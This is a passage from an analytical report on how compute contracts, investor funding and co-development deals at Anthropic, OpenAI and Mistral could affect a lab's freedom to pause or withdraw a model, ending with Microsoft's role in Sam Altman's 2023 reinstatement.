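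Fixed computing costs can help a lab while it is growing. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later. According to Zinner, Anthropic says this share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. If a lab's revenue falls, its fixed costs stay the same and take up a larger share of revenue.

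### A contract that either side can end

SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, sells Anthropic capacity on Nvidia chips and also develops Grok, a rival to Claude. It did not take part in the share sale that Anthropic held for its suppliers in November 2026.

The first non-cancellable periods in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice, so Anthropic could pay much less than the $120.5 billion maximum. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, it would pay SpaceXAI more each quarter than the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums combined. Anthropic could therefore avoid a large part of its 2027 computing bill by cancelling.

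This flexibility is of little use in a short pause. If Anthropic withdrew a model for three months and gave notice the same day, it would still pay SpaceXAI for 90 more days, about $9.3 billion at the full rate, and then lose the capacity just as it was ready to sell the model again. Cancelling makes sense only if Anthropic expects to need less computing for much longer than three months.

SpaceXAI can also end its contract on 90 days' notice. If it did so during a busy year, Anthropic would have those 90 days to replace capacity worth $3.1 billion a month, and developers have sometimes waited months for chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't end their contracts as easily. Take-or-pay contracts protect the lab's supply as well as the cloud provider's income, so a lab that wants the freedom to stop buying may have to let its supplier cancel too.

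SpaceX has a strong reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the yearly value of Anthropic's supply contract equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

### The money that flows back

Each of the three clouds has also bought Anthropic shares. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the listing and Google about $23 billion, and Google added another $10 billion in November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are therefore nearly four times Google's investment, and its minimum payments to Amazon are about six times Amazon's. The clouds must spend much of this money building and running data centres, so it is not all profit.

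Some of the investment is milestone funding, which an investor releases only when a stated target is met. Three arrangements show how these conditions could affect a slowdown.

Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares. At the end of June, Anthropic could ask for up to $20 billion more at any time through December 2030, and had drawn none of it. Access to that money depends partly on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that it had exceeded those targets in the past, but the targets are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell how large a fall in revenue would let Google defer the money.

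EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Google's purchase of shares alongside the listing would also reduce the amount left under the financing agreement. Google used the option in full, so about $10 billion should still be available.

This kind of funding comes when a lab needs it least. If Anthropic withdrew a popular model, its revenue would drop, and Google could then delay money that would help cover the gap. Using a twelve-month total softens this somewhat. If a lab earning $17 billion a quarter lost $6.8 billion in one quarter, its revenue would fall 40% for that quarter but only 10% over twelve months.

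Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon called them only "certain commercial milestones" when it announced the deal. Zinner describes them as targets for Anthropic to meet, while Rijo describes supplier financing tied to how many chips arrive. Amazon builds the data centres, so if the payments depend on chip deliveries, it has some influence over when they fall due. On either reading, a lab that asked Amazon to build more slowly would probably wait longer for the money.

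Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic in place of rent, so Anthropic receives no cash for them. The rent comes to about $125.2 billion over five years, and the $42 billion of notes could cover a third of it. Anthropic pays 9% interest on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used a note to pay $1 billion of rent and left it unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

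Unlike Google's funding, Broadcom's notes might make a pause easier. If Anthropic still met the agreement's conditions, it could preserve cash by paying the rent with notes while a model was off the market. It would still bear the cost of the pause later, with interest.

### Amazon's loans and the right of set-off

Amazon made its first investments in Anthropic through interest-free convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, at roughly $3.37 each. At the $83 listing price, those shares were worth about $152.8 billion. Most of the notes had not yet converted when trading began, for a reason related to Amazon's ownership cap.

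If some of these notes are still loans when they mature, Anthropic must repay them. Amazon may then subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (known as set-off). For example, if Anthropic owed Amazon $5 billion on the notes and Amazon owed Anthropic $6 billion, Amazon could cancel the debt and pay Anthropic $1 billion.

A creditor with this right doesn't have to wait for payment or go to court. Cloud marketplaces collect money from customers and pass it on to the lab after taking a fee, as EconoTimes described. If the commercial agreements cover those sales, Amazon would already hold the money it needed. This would hurt Anthropic most when it was short of cash, perhaps after a long withdrawal had reduced its income.

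For now, however, the right is worth little to Amazon, because taking repayment would mean giving up shares worth many times the loan. Conversion would remain far more attractive even after a sharp fall in Anthropic's share price, which would have to drop by about 96% to reach $3.37. The set-off protects Amazon only in a collapse, so it isn't a practical way to punish a three-month pause.

### Why a 12% cap allows a 14.6% stake

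The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon had chosen not to waive its cap, yet Anthropic's November filing projected that Amazon would hold 14.7% after the listing, and the final prospectus put the figure at 14.6%.

The most likely explanation is that the two percentages use different totals. The 14.6% is Amazon's 1.94 billion shares divided by the 13.2 billion shares then outstanding. Companies also count shares on a diluted basis, which includes shares they may have to issue later, such as those for employees' stock options. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the broadest count in Anthropic's prospectus is 18.1 billion shares. Amazon's holding would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares, which is between the two counts.

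The conversions at the listing support this. Of Amazon's 1.94 billion shares, about 293 million came from notes that converted at the offering. The other 1.64 billion already made up 12.4% of the shares outstanding. If the cap were measured against that total, Amazon would have exceeded it before converting any notes. The cap must therefore use a larger total or another adjustment, but none of the accounts quoted here gives the formula.

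The remaining notes, which represent about 1.55 billion shares, became "rollover notes" that convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. If all of them converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic. Google owned 13.4% after it bought its $10 billion of shares, so it stayed below its cap. If the purchase had taken Google over the cap, it would have received fewer shares and a rollover note for the rest.

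The caps do little to protect a lab's freedom. Amazon can waive its cap when it wants to, and its shares are non-voting anyway. The cap mainly keeps some of Amazon's investment as debt, about $5.2 billion at the original value, which Anthropic would owe in cash if the notes matured unconverted. Amazon would presumably waive the cap first, since the shares were worth about $128 billion at the listing price.

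### What a three-month withdrawal would cost

The prospectus makes it possible to estimate what take-or-pay adds to the cost of a pause. The example needs five assumptions.

- Without the withdrawal, Anthropic would earn $17.0 billion in the quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026.
- The withdrawn model earns 40% of that revenue. This is a guess, chosen to represent a leading model.
- Customers of that model spend nothing on Anthropic's other models while it is gone.
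- The three cloud contracts cost $8.6 billion a quarter, and the model uses 40% of the capacity they supply.
- Fees to the clouds' marketplaces, other suppliers and all other costs stay out of the calculation.

Lost revenue is 40% of $17.0 billion, or $6.8 billion. If Anthropic paid only for the computing it used, it could save $3.4 billion by using 40% less capacity, but under take-or-pay it saves nothing.

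| | Paying only for use | Take-or-pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $6.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Computing bill avoided | $3.4 billion | $0 |
| **Net cost of the withdrawal** | **$3.4 billion** | **$6.8 billion** |

Take-or-pay roughly doubles the cost of withdrawing the model because the minimums equal about half of revenue. If *s* is the model's share of both revenue and computing, *R* is quarterly revenue and *C* is the committed computing bill, withdrawal costs *s* × (*R* − *C*) when the lab pays for use and *s* × *R* under take-or-pay. The second is *R* / (*R* − *C*) times the first, or 17.0 / 8.4, which is about two. The guess of 40% for *s* doesn't affect this ratio, though a share of 20% would halve both costs.

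Once a lab must pay for computing capacity anyway, running a model on it costs almost nothing extra. Anthropic therefore keeps nearly all the revenue from leaving a doubtful model on sale, while a lab that paid only for the capacity it used would keep about half. This gives Anthropic a stronger incentive to keep selling, even though neither Amazon nor Google has asked for anything.

The $6.8 billion withdrawal would use up less than 3% of about $249.5 billion in Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and share sale proceeds. That total doesn't account for fees or for anything the company spent or earned after September. Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September 2026. The listing then brought in about $91.6 billion, and seven suppliers paid another $26.0 billion for shares in a private sale on the same terms, according to Anthropic (2026).

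Several of the assumptions probably make the cost look too high. Some customers would move to an older Claude model, and Anthropic would keep the revenue from them. Anthropic also manages its chips from several suppliers as one pool, so it could use the freed capacity to serve other models, run experiments or train the next model sooner. Using it for training would mean that withdrawing one model sped up the development of another, so a lab that pauses a release under take-or-pay has not necessarily slowed down.

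Other assumptions make the cost look too low. The example counts only the three cloud minimums, but Anthropic's commitments for the following year are twice as large. At $17.5 billion a quarter, with flat revenue, a lab that paid only for use would lose nothing by withdrawing the model, because it would save about $7.0 billion on computing and lose $6.8 billion in sales. The whole cost of the pause would then come from the contracts. However, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and growth would bring the ratio back down.

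Customers who leave may also stay away. If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue went to a rival during the withdrawal and never came back, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion in every later quarter. After a year, these losses would match the cost of the withdrawal. Mowshowitz, a commentator drawing on market talk, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' view that its models had slipped relative to OpenAI's. Seasonal effects may also have played a part. If he is right, customers react quickly even when a lab has merely fallen behind.

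Withdrawing the same model for a year would cost about $27 billion on these assumptions, or 11% of the reserves. If Anthropic sold nothing, its reserves would cover the next year's commitments about three and a half times over, but that ignores salaries and all other expenses. It also assumes the bills stay level, although SpaceXAI's contract ends by 2029 and can end sooner, and the additional Google chips start to arrive in 2028. Anthropic could perhaps survive a few years without sales, but by then its rivals would have taken most of its customers.

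### How AMD and Nvidia tied OpenAI's money to its growth

OpenAI's chip suppliers have rewarded expansion in other ways. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, announced in October 2025 that it would supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of chips. It also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each.

OpenAI earns its AMD shares in stages. The first batch becomes available when it deploys the first gigawatt. Later batches depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price, which must reach $600 for the last one. At that price all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. If OpenAI postponed its data centres, it would receive the shares later and might never receive some of them.

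In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in instalments, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The instalments would have averaged $10 billion per gigawatt, so a slower rollout would have delayed the funding. The letter was not a binding contract, and when OpenAI announced a funding round in February 2026 that also included Amazon, Nvidia's part was $30 billion.

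AMD pays OpenAI in AMD shares for buying AMD chips, whereas it pays Anthropic cash for Anthropic's shares. Under a hardware supply agreement of July 2026, AMD committed to buy up to $5.0 billion of Anthropic's stock, and it bought $2.5 billion in the private sale alongside the listing. Nvidia bought $10 billion in the same sale. It had agreed a year earlier to invest up to that amount, and Cape Fear Advisors infers that the purchase fulfilled the agreement.

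A warrant puts less pressure on a lab than a take-or-pay minimum does. If OpenAI slowed down, it would miss a gain but would not owe AMD money for the shares it failed to earn. The pressure would be greater if OpenAI had planned to sell the shares to pay for the chips, because a delay would then cost it both the discount and the cash. At $600 a share, the warrant would be worth slightly less than the $100 billion that OpenAI has separately promised to Amazon, and well under half of the $250 billion it has promised to Microsoft.

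### Could the same deals make a lab more independent?

Compute-for-equity deals arguably make it harder for a lab to slow down, especially if it depends on one supplier. Before 2025, OpenAI could buy new computing capacity only from Microsoft, which gave Microsoft a veto over its growth. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, as well as smaller companies such as Akamai and Nscale, and it uses four kinds of chip. If one supplier threatened to hold back capacity unless Anthropic released a model, Anthropic could move some work elsewhere. Other labs would need a great deal of engineering to run their models on such a mix of chips, work that Anthropic has already done.

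Anthropic's reserves also make it easier to slow down, because money from selling shares doesn't have to be repaid if a model stays off the market. The business had also begun to generate cash, about $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 by Mowshowitz's account. With $249.5 billion, the company could pay the three cloud minimums for about seven years without selling anything, if it had no other costs. A lab that depended on its next funding round would have much less room to refuse an investor's request. The suppliers' $26 billion therefore made Anthropic more independent of them in this respect, and they paid the same price as the public for shares without an ordinary vote.

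Some suppliers depend on Anthropic more than it depends on them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with each supplier equals 39% of Akamai's revenue, 39% of Broadcom's and about 23 times Nscale's. Those companies would have good reason to renegotiate if Anthropic ran into trouble. But Anthropic's yearly payments equal only about 4.1% of revenue for Google's parent, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, so any of these three large cloud providers could afford to hold Anthropic to its contract.

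Yet Amazon also has a lot to lose as a shareholder. It valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $238.7 billion on 30 September 2026, more than twice everything Anthropic has promised to pay it by 2036. If a dispute over minimum payments cut that value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of the payments, so it might well prefer to let Anthropic pay late. But Amazon also benefits from a high share price, and so from Anthropic's continued growth. A cloud company with such a stake might therefore accept late payment during a pause and still dislike the pause.

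Having several suppliers also helps less when they have similar interests. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell Claude and compete with it, so Anthropic would face the same conflict of interest if it switched from one to another. Anthropic warned investors that the clouds may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, including rivals they have invested in. It added that the clouds can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms.

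The contracts are only one reason not to slow down, and perhaps not the main one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A lab that believes this would hesitate to pause even if all its computing were free. Take-or-pay contracts add a fixed bill during a pause, and also during smaller, more ordinary delays, such as holding a model back for another month of tests.

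## What do co-development and sector partnerships oblige a lab to build?

A co-development right obliges a lab to build a product or model with its investor, or for it. This restricts the lab in a way that a take-or-pay contract does not, since a lab that must keep paying for computers can still decide what to build with them. Amazon has the clearest co-development right in any published deal. When it invested in OpenAI on 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to build a platform for AI agents with AWS and to develop customised models for Amazon's products.

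Companies from other industries have made similar deals, with weaker obligations. ASML, a Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on chips, bought about 11% of the French lab Mistral in September 2025, but the companies did not name anything that Mistral has to build. Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but OpenAI dropped Sora in March 2026, before the deal was final.

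An obligation to build matters most when a lab wants to hold something back. Suppose OpenAI decides not to release a new model because it gives dangerous help with cyberattacks. An ordinary customer would have no claim to the model, and neither would Microsoft, because its right to have OpenAI's products ship first on Azure covers only products that OpenAI launches. A partner to whom OpenAI had promised the model would have a claim, and OpenAI would have to offer a substitute, renegotiate or break the contract.

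| | Amazon and OpenAI | ASML and Mistral | Disney and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab must deliver | A platform for agents and customised models | Nothing specific | Videos and images of more than 200 characters |
| Who may use the result | AWS customers; Amazon's developers | ASML, and probably its customers through its machines | The public, with selected videos on Disney+ |
| Who sets the usage rules | Not published | Not published | Disney limited the characters; OpenAI ran the safeguards |
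| How either side leaves | Under an unpublished agreement | Not published | OpenAI closed Sora before the final contracts |

### What OpenAI agreed to build with Amazon

The main joint product is the Stateful Runtime Environment, which will be available on Bedrock. It stores an agent's progress and gives the agent computing power and access to other software. OpenAI announced that the runtime would be "trained to run optimally on AWS's infrastructure" and integrated with AgentCore, Amazon's set of tools for running agents. Some of OpenAI's engineering work on the product will therefore be of little use on another cloud, which gives Amazon some leverage over OpenAI in later negotiations.

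The companies did not say which of OpenAI's models the runtime must use. If OpenAI withdrew one model for safety reasons, it could probably keep the product running with an older one. Keeping it running would be much harder if OpenAI stopped supplying models to Amazon altogether. The published terms therefore leave OpenAI considerable freedom over any single model, though the contract may be more specific.

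The companies expected to launch the runtime within a few months of the announcement. Amazon listed the runtime's development among its forward-looking statements, so the announced timing was a forecast, though the contract may contain a firm deadline.

OpenAI's promise to develop customised models for Amazon is closer to an obligation to build a particular model. Amazon's developers will use these models, alongside Amazon's own Nova models, in products that serve customers directly. The announcement leaves unclear who will do the customising. OpenAI might train special versions itself, which would take up its researchers' time and require separate safety tests, since extra training can change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Or it might give Amazon's teams the tools to adapt existing models, which would leave OpenAI with less to build but also less control over the result. The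 arrangement may combine both, since the companies wrote that they would "collaborate to develop" the models and that Amazon's teams could "tailor" them.

Amazon's other rights do not oblige OpenAI to build anything new. AWS has the exclusive right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform, so OpenAI cannot let companies such as Google sell it, but OpenAI can still sell it directly. Nothing in the announcement prevents OpenAI from changing Frontier or shutting it down.

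OpenAI also agreed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. A large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt, according to GeekWire. The commitment covers Trainium3 and its successor, Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to spend a total of $138 billion on Amazon's chips and hardware over eight years, nearly three times what Amazon invested.

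Buying this capacity also creates work for OpenAI, whose engineers have to make its models run well on Amazon's chips. The companies said the capacity would support the runtime, Frontier and "other advanced workloads". OpenAI would still have to use the chips if few customers bought the runtime, though it could presumably use them for something else.

Neither company said whose rules apply to customers of the runtime. Suppose OpenAI suspected that an agent on Bedrock was breaking into computer networks. The agent's memory and files would be on Amazon's cloud, so OpenAI might need Amazon to share records or suspend the customer. The contract could let OpenAI cut the customer off or leave that decision to Amazon. For a lab that relies on monitoring to keep a risky model safe, these terms may matter more than the launch date.

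### What the securities filing shows

The main obligations are in the Joint Collaboration Agreement, which Amazon and OpenAI have not published. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), its notice to US securities regulators, describes the agreement in half a sentence: "certain services using OpenAI models" will be available to Amazon and on AWS. Amazon didn't file the cloud contract either, but it did file a redacted copy of the letter governing the second part of its investment.

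The letter made part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI depend on their collaboration on joint products. Amazon was to pay $15 billion by the end of March 2026 and up to $35 billion more later. The $35 billion commitment would end automatically if either company validly ended the collaboration agreement before Amazon had paid it, so OpenAI risked losing up to 70% of the total investment.

Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, at the price set in February. It had to buy them if OpenAI met certain milestones, which the companies redacted, or listed its shares in the United States. For a listing, Amazon had at least four weeks to buy after OpenAI gave notice. The commitment was due to expire at the end of 2028.

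Some of the redacted terms can be partly inferred from how the rest of the letter uses them. One of the conditions for payment concerned a "Specified Event". OpenAI had to tell Amazon about any such event within two business days after its senior management learned of it, and Amazon could postpone its purchase until the event ended. If one began before a listing and was still going on a year afterwards, the commitment would lapse.

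This sounds like a continuing problem, such as a lawsuit or a court order that stopped OpenAI from supplying Amazon, rather than a target for OpenAI to reach. A dispute with Microsoft over Azure's exclusive rights would fit, since those rights were still in force when the companies signed the letter. This is a guess, because the definition is fully redacted.

The letter also defines a "Material Breach", but the companies redacted the definition. The public text doesn't use the term anywhere else, so it must appear in a redacted passage, most likely the two conditions headed "Commercial Agreements". If so, Amazon could perhaps have withheld the money if OpenAI had seriously broken its promises about the runtime or the chips. The public text does not show whether a delay for safety testing would have counted as a material breach.

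If either company broke the letter, it could owe at most the unpaid part of the $35 billion, except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct. This cap does not limit claims under the collaboration agreement or the cloud contract, so Amazon could sue separately if OpenAI failed to deliver a joint product. Outsiders cannot see whether the collaboration agreement has its own limit on damages.

### Did Amazon pay the remaining $35 billion?

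Amazon has paid the full $50 billion it committed to invest in OpenAI. It invested $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's filing of 31 July. Amazon did not explain the timing of the payments.

Before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. The filed letter confirms that a public listing was a trigger. No public document confirms the AGI trigger, though the redacted milestones could include it.

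Sam Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That rules out deals that end at AGI, but not the reported term, under which reaching AGI would have made a payment fall due. GeekWire nonetheless took it as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. An AGI trigger would have given OpenAI a $35 billion incentive to declare AGI early, unless someone else had to confirm the declaration.

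OpenAI had not gone public when Amazon paid. 张's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had not achieved a major AI breakthrough either. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract in April. Before they did, Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon deal.

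Amazon's second-quarter purchase of $13.7 billion in OpenAI shares was probably voluntary. If OpenAI had met a milestone, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares within days of receiving notice. However, the letter allowed a partial purchase if the law let Amazon buy only some of the shares, so a pending regulatory approval might explain the split instead. The final $21.3 billion purchase could have been voluntary or could have followed an undisclosed milestone.

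Amazon had a financial reason to wait. Its price was fixed, so if OpenAI's shares had risen 20% by 2028, Amazon could still have bought $42 billion worth for $35 billion. By paying early, Amazon gave up the chance to see how OpenAI did first. But OpenAI needed money for computing, some of which it had promised to buy from Amazon, and both companies wanted the joint products to succeed. These reasons probably outweighed the benefit of waiting once the April agreement allowed OpenAI to sell on any cloud.

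Amazon lost some leverage over OpenAI when it finished buying the shares it had committed to buy. The conditions attached to that commitment ended too, including one that let Amazon withhold the money if OpenAI agreed to sell itself. Amazon now owns about 5% of OpenAI, according to the Financial Times, and can no longer withhold this money if OpenAI delays a joint product. It still has whatever rights the collaboration agreement gives it, and OpenAI still owes it the cloud spending.

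### What ASML got from Mistral

ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, far less than Amazon paid for a much smaller share of OpenAI. ASML (2025) described the deal as a long-term collaboration agreement to "explore" the use of AI models in its products, research and operations. ASML hoped to develop better chipmaking machines and bring them to market faster. The announcement also mentions possible joint research, but no model, budget or delivery date.

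An agreement to explore can still impose duties, such as assigning engineers to a project. But if Mistral decided not to release a new model, ASML would have no obvious claim under the published terms. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the partnership went beyond "a traditional vendor-client relationship". Under those terms, it differs from an ordinary customer contract mainly in that ASML holds shares in Mistral and has a seat on its Strategic Committee, which ASML gave to its finance chief, Roger Dassen.

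The seat gives ASML an advisory role in Mistral's "future strategy and technology decisions". ASML could use it to suggest that Mistral build models suited to engineering. Mistral might well listen to an 11% shareholder, but it would not be obliged to build such models.

ASML and Mistral did not say who would own a jointly built model or who else could use it. A model trained on ASML's designs could reveal trade secrets, so ASML would probably want to keep it from other chip-equipment makers. A restriction on that model alone would constrain Mistral little. A ban on working with ASML's competitors at all would constrain it much more, but there is no sign that ASML asked for one.

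ASML has less reason than Amazon to control how its partner sells AI. It doesn't run a cloud business or sell a rival chatbot, so it gains nothing from being the exclusive distributor of Mistral's models, but it does want them to be good at its own work. This may be why its published rights concern advice and collaboration, whereas Amazon's also cover distribution and chips.

### What happened when OpenAI dropped Sora

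In its agreement with OpenAI, Disney also agreed to supply material for the lab's products. In late 2025 Disney announced a three-year licence that would let users make short videos in Sora and images in ChatGPT Images with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants to buy more shares.

Disney would also become a major customer, using OpenAI's models to build tools and giving ChatGPT to its employees. This was an ordinary customer contract, since nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI had to make a special model for Disney. The companies did plan to work together on new Disney+ features, but they did not describe them.

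The announcement gives more detail about usage rules than either Amazon or ASML did. The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reported that it also ruled out scenes involving sex, drugs or alcohol, and scenes with other companies' characters. Disney set these limits on its own characters, while OpenAI remained responsible for safeguards across the service, promising to maintain controls against illegal and harmful content and to have policies suited to users' ages. These rules made OpenAI's product more restricted than it might otherwise have been, so an investor's rights do not always push a lab towards a looser release.

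When Disney announced the agreement, the companies still had to negotiate the contracts and get their boards' approval. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, which it had launched as a separate app six months earlier, and that it and Disney were ending their partnership. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI was trying to simplify its range of products. The Express Tribune's *Disney's $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) cited people close to the deal who said the companies had never finalised it and no money had changed hands.

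Reports differ on how OpenAI would have paid for the characters. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* mentioned an undisclosed rate for each use, while Bloomberg Law reported that the deal consisted entirely of warrants, with no cash licence fee. Both could be true if OpenAI meant to pay in warrants according to use. Either way, Disney's expected return depended on OpenAI doing well, so Disney had some reason to accept the closure of a product that OpenAI no longer wanted.

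OpenAI was evidently able to withdraw Sora even though a prospective investor was counting on it. Doing so meant giving up $1 billion, less than 1% of the $110 billion funding round OpenAI had announced a month earlier. The case is weak evidence about larger deals because OpenAI had no final contract to break and withdrew Sora for commercial rather than safety reasons.

Even a signed licence might not have forced OpenAI to keep Sora running, because a licence to use characters normally allows a company to make something without requiring it to. Disney would have had a stronger claim if OpenAI had promised to supply a certain number of videos to Disney+ or to keep the service open for all three years, but the announcement contains neither promise.

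### What a stricter obligation would look like

A drug company might want a firmer commitment than any of these investors published, because it has private laboratory data that could make a model much more useful. Suppose it invests in a lab and pays $200 million for a model trained on that data. Under the contract, the lab must deliver the model within 18 months, and only the drug company may use it.

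Here the lab would have to build a particular model by a particular date. If the model turned out to be good at designing poisons as well as medicines, the lab might want to delay delivery to add safeguards. The drug company could reply that it had paid for the model, that its scientists were trained to handle dangerous substances, and that every month of delay held up a treatment. Both positions would be reasonable, and who had the final say would depend on the contract.

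The lab's control over the model would also depend on how it delivered it. If the lab ran the model on its own computers and let the drug company send it questions, the lab could monitor use and switch the model off. If the lab handed over the weights, the drug company could keep using the model after the partnership ended, and the lab could not add a safeguard later without the company's cooperation.

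The lab could protect itself with contract terms that extend the deadline if the model fails a safety test, and that let the lab refund the money instead of delivering the model. The drug company would probably ask for a lower price or an independent tester in return, since the lab could otherwise use safety as an excuse for running late. OpenAI and Amazon may have agreed on similar terms for the customised models, but any such terms would be in their collaboration agreement, which neither company has published.

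## Can an investor without votes influence a lab's decisions?

An investor can influence a lab without holding a vote. The clearest example is from November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and OpenAI reinstated him within five days. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and most of the staff threatened to accept. Their threat probably mattered more than anything Microsoft did alone, but the job offers made the threat much easier to carry out.

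Commercial contracts also give investors influence outside a crisis. The UK competition regulator concluded in 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Amazon and Google have no ordinary vote at Anthropic, but they and Microsoft run the marketplaces that bring in a large share of Anthropic's revenue.

### Five days in November 2023

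Six people sat on the nonprofit's board at the start of that month. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. Microsoft was the largest investor and could vote on matters such as mergers and restructurings, but not on the choice of chief executive. Its 2019 and 2021 contracts had allowed it to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 contract removed that right.

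The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, pieced together what happened next from the companies' internal documents in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025):

- **17 November.** The board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Brockman as a director. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.
- **19 November.** Late in the evening, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab, which would be a Microsoft subsidiary.
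- **20 November.** A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened in a public letter to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down.
- **21 November.** In the morning, Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to move. That evening, OpenAI announced Altman's return.

Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. D'Angelo stayed.

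A director appointed by Microsoft would probably not have saved Altman's job. Four of the six directors removed him, so even with a seventh on his side, he would have lost four to three. The director might have warned Microsoft in time for it to object privately, though the four could have hidden their plans from that person too.

The directors had formal control throughout, including over who led OpenAI, and nothing in Microsoft's contracts required them to change their minds. But by 21 November, refusing to do so might have left them running a company with few employees. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and ran the data centres those models depended on, so it could offer the staff a way to continue much the same work, which no other employer could.

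### Did the staff or Microsoft bring Altman back?

The CMA considered Microsoft's role closely, because the power to choose OpenAI's chief executive might have given Microsoft control of the company. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the letter. Microsoft also had very little direct contact with the directors, since it dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI.

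The staff's threat seems to have been more necessary than Microsoft's offer. If Microsoft had hired only Altman and Brockman, the board would have lost two people it had already pushed aside and could have looked for a successor. Losing most of the researchers and engineers would have been much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also attributes Altman's return to the employees' protest, without mentioning Microsoft's offer.

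The two causes are hard to separate because the staff threatened to go to Microsoft. Resigning is risky for someone who doesn't know where they will work next or whether their colleagues will be there, and Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk. Without it, some staff might have followed Altman to a new company or joined a rival, but probably more slowly and in smaller groups, which would have given the board time to negotiate.

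Other pressures had little to do with Microsoft. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave few details, so staff had little reason to take their side. Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before helping to remove him, yet he signed the staff letter three days later. Employees also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to press reports at the time.

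Satya Nadella's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit helps explain Microsoft's motives. Nadella said he had feared that OpenAI's employees would leave "en masse", which would have hurt both companies, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Courthouse News reported that he called OpenAI's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new company or working for Google or Musk. Redmondmag (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported his concern about Google.

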